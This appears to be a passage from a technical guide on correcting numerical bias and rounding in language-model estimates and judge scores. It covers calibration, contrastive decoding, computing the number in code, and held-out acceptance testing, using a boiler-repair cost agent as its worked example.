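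Division has two other limits. The ratios are unstable when an answer's probability under the blank prompt is small. If 47 appeared in 5 of 100 sampled replies to that prompt, its true probability could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and an answer that never appeared would get an infinite weight. Division also fails if an agent ignores its invoices completely. Its probabilities are then the same with and without them, so every ratio is 1 and the correction doesn't favor any answer.

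In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) replaced the blank prompt with a request for a random number. They tested five small open models as judges. A setting, λ, controls how much of the preference is divided out, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The table shows the average rank correlation between the models' scores and human scores. In the last column, the random-number request also included the judging instructions.

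| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with the task's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |

The averages make the method look more consistent across models than it is. On sentence similarity, more than four-fifths of the average gain came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

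The correction can increase the bias if the model's preference is measured with the wrong question. In the helpfulness task, most of the models gave too many replies a 3 out of 4 but rarely picked 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Random picks are a poor guide to cost estimates for the same reason. For the boiler agent, the blank prompt should be the normal prompt with the amounts removed.

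### Subtracting a smaller model's preference

Contrastive decoding takes the unwanted preference from a second model. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a main model and a smaller "assistant" from the same family score the same summary, then chose the score with the highest value of:

log P(main model) − λ × log P(assistant)

When λ is 1, this is the same division as before, except that the divisor comes from a model that has seen the case. The method works if the two models share a preference for certain scores and the assistant is bad at the task. Fujinuma's assistants were very bad at it. Qwen2.5-3B's scores had an average rank correlation of −0.02 with human scores, so subtracting its preferences removed very little knowledge of the task.

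The five-point scale ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7, which should make no difference to a good judge. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation with human scores nevertheless varied from 0.313 to 0.468:

| Range | Qwen2.5-14B alone | With the 3B assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 |

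Almost all of the improvement was on the two unusual ranges, so a developer who could use a scale from 1 to 5 would gain practically nothing from the second model. Results for Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B assistant were more mixed, with gains on two ranges and small losses on the other two.

On the 1-to-5 range, replacing the 3B assistant with the better Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation from 0.470 to 0.282. The 7B model was a fairly competent judge, so subtracting its scores also removed correct judgements. The same could happen with the boiler agent if the small model can read invoices, because the method would then subtract the evidence along with the bias. The method also requires token probabilities and running a second model.

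Changing the scale is usually the simpler option. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared it with raising the temperature and recalibrating the output distribution. Adjusting the score range reduced heaping and improved agreement with human scores the most, which fits the small improvement from rating confidence out of 20 instead of 100. They had no rule for finding the best range in advance, so each candidate scale needs to be tested on cases with known answers.

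### Giving the number to code

All the methods so far adjust a number that the model produces. It is often better to produce the number with ordinary software and use the model only for the parts that require reading.

For the boiler repair, the model can extract the date, type of job and amount from each invoice, and a calculator can average the relevant amounts, so the result necessarily depends on the invoices. The developer still has to check the extraction, and the model still has to decide which invoices are relevant, because a calculator will average any amounts it is given, even if they come from forty window-cleaning bills.

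If the developer has records of past repairs, a fitted model can go further:

actual cost = a + b × (average of the invoices) + c × (agent's estimate)

The coefficient c shows whether the agent's estimate improves on the plain average. If c is close to 0, the developer can drop the agent's estimate. If c is clearly positive, the estimate probably reflects useful information, such as a note about an unusually old boiler, and the equation gives it a suitable weight. The term a captures any constant error, such as always adding $200.

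Simulations need a spread of values instead of one best estimate. A program that generates commuters' timetables can draw departure times from the empirical distribution in a travel survey and ask the model only to write a narrative of the day that fits them. The sampled times will include the survey respondents' rounding, which is correct if the simulation is meant to reproduce what people report.

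A random-number generator should make arbitrary choices. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* includes an example where a model's favourites are dangerous. A security agent inspects one of four servers on each request, and an attacker who has watched its habits attacks the server it inspects least. The attacker's success rate is 1 minus that server's share of inspections. If the agent chooses evenly, the rate is 75%, the lowest possible. The models were told to choose each server with equal probability, but over 1,024 separate calls, the attacker's success rate would have been 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

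Ansari suggests either limiting a model's probabilities to the valid answers and sampling from those, or using an external random number generator. Only the generator gives an even spread, because removing invalid answers doesn't correct a model's preference among the valid ones, such as when it gives 17 a probability of 1.000.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that must call an external generator has only learned the vocabulary of probability. In its proposed method, the model gets its random draw from text and arithmetic, without tools. Someone who needs a fair draw has no reason to avoid a tool that already works, though the method matters for understanding what models can do. Random text from a model is a poor substitute for a generator. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, repeatedly began supposedly independent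 strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If the model has to make the choice itself, a program can put a random number in its prompt. In the study with the patrol example, Google DeepMind researchers found that frontier models can convert a supplied random number into a draw from a simple distribution, although they can fail when the conversion is complicated.

### The acceptance test

A fix passes if error falls or evidence sensitivity rises on held-out items, meaning cases that played no part in designing or tuning it. For the boiler agent, the steps are:

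1. Set aside past repairs with known costs before adjusting anything.
2. Run the old and new versions on these repairs, and compare their absolute errors repair by repair.
3. Repeat the experiment with matched prompts, and measure the slopes on the invoices, the approval limit and the unrelated invoices.
4. Compute the heaping index last, as a description of what changed.

Comparing errors on the same repairs before and after the fix keeps the sample manageable. If the fix lowers the average error by $10 and the change has a standard deviation of $40 across repairs, about 125 repairs give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

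Testing a correction on held-out data matters because the correction can overfit the cases used to tune it. When Asato and colleagues raised the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10, the average correlation on new summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314 for the version with the task's instructions, even though they still chose λ on separate development data.

A lower heaping index is not enough to pass. If the developer replaced every $500 with a random whole number from 450 to 549, the agent would become like the invented agent described earlier, whose final digits were evenly distributed but which did not use the evidence.

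Adding noise reduces accuracy more when the agent is already accurate. If an agent calculates every cost correctly and then rounds to the nearest $100, its average error is $25. Adding random noise of up to $50 in either direction hides the rounding but raises the average error to about $33.

A model with flatter scores can be less accurate. Sato and colleagues had four base language models and their tuned versions score translations from 0 to 9. For English to German, the tuned Mistral-7B gave very concentrated scores and its base version did not, but the tuned model's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with human scores, compared with 0.11 for the base model. The tuned version agreed better with people in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair. Among all the models, more concentrated scores went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.60), so heaping was a useful warning sign,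 but switching from a tuned model to its base version to reduce heaping would usually have reduced agreement with people.

The developer should look at error and sensitivity together, because either can improve without the agent weighing the evidence any better. If true repair costs are spread evenly from $200 to $1,200, an agent that switches from always answering $500 to always answering $700 lowers its mean error from $290 to $250, but it still ignores every invoice. Sensitivity can also rise too far, if the agent starts to follow two unreliable invoices as closely as forty good ones. In the investment advice study, web search made the percentages less round without making the advice more personal.

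Random noise is the right fix when a choice is arbitrary and predictability is the problem, such as choosing which server to inspect when no answer is better than another. It is also the right fix when too many tasks would run at the same time, which is why Claude Code shifts the run times of scheduled tasks. The fix worked if the choices are evenly spread in the first case, or if the server stops overloading in the second.

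### Checklist

| Result of the audit | Remedy | What the retest should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heaping no greater than in a suitable reference | None | – |
| Expected slope, with rounding too small to affect the decision | None, or a request for the unrounded figure | No increase in error |
| Expected slope, but coarse rounding | A calculator, or the mean of the token probabilities | Lower error |
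| Expected slope, with a constant error | A fitted model based on past cases | Lower error |
| Slope near 0 and the same answer everywhere | Extraction by the model and calculation by code | Slope near its expected value and lower error |
| Slope too low, with a strong preference on the blank prompt | Division by the blank probabilities, adjusted for real base rates | Higher slope and lower error |
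| Answer follows the approval limit | Removal of the limit from the prompt that asks for the estimate | Slope on the limit near 0 |
| Answer follows unrelated invoices | A relevance check before the calculation | Slope near 0 for unrelated invoices only |
| Tied scores or confidence ratings that leave too few thresholds | The mean of the token probabilities, or of several sampled answers | Better ranking of held-out cases |
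| Favourite scores that change with the range | A different range, then contrastive decoding if the range is fixed | Closer agreement with human scores |
| Favourites among equally good answers, or many agents choosing the same time | A random generator or shifted run times | An even spread, or no overload |
| Simulated people with unrealistic values | Draws from an empirical distribution | A match with held-out survey data |
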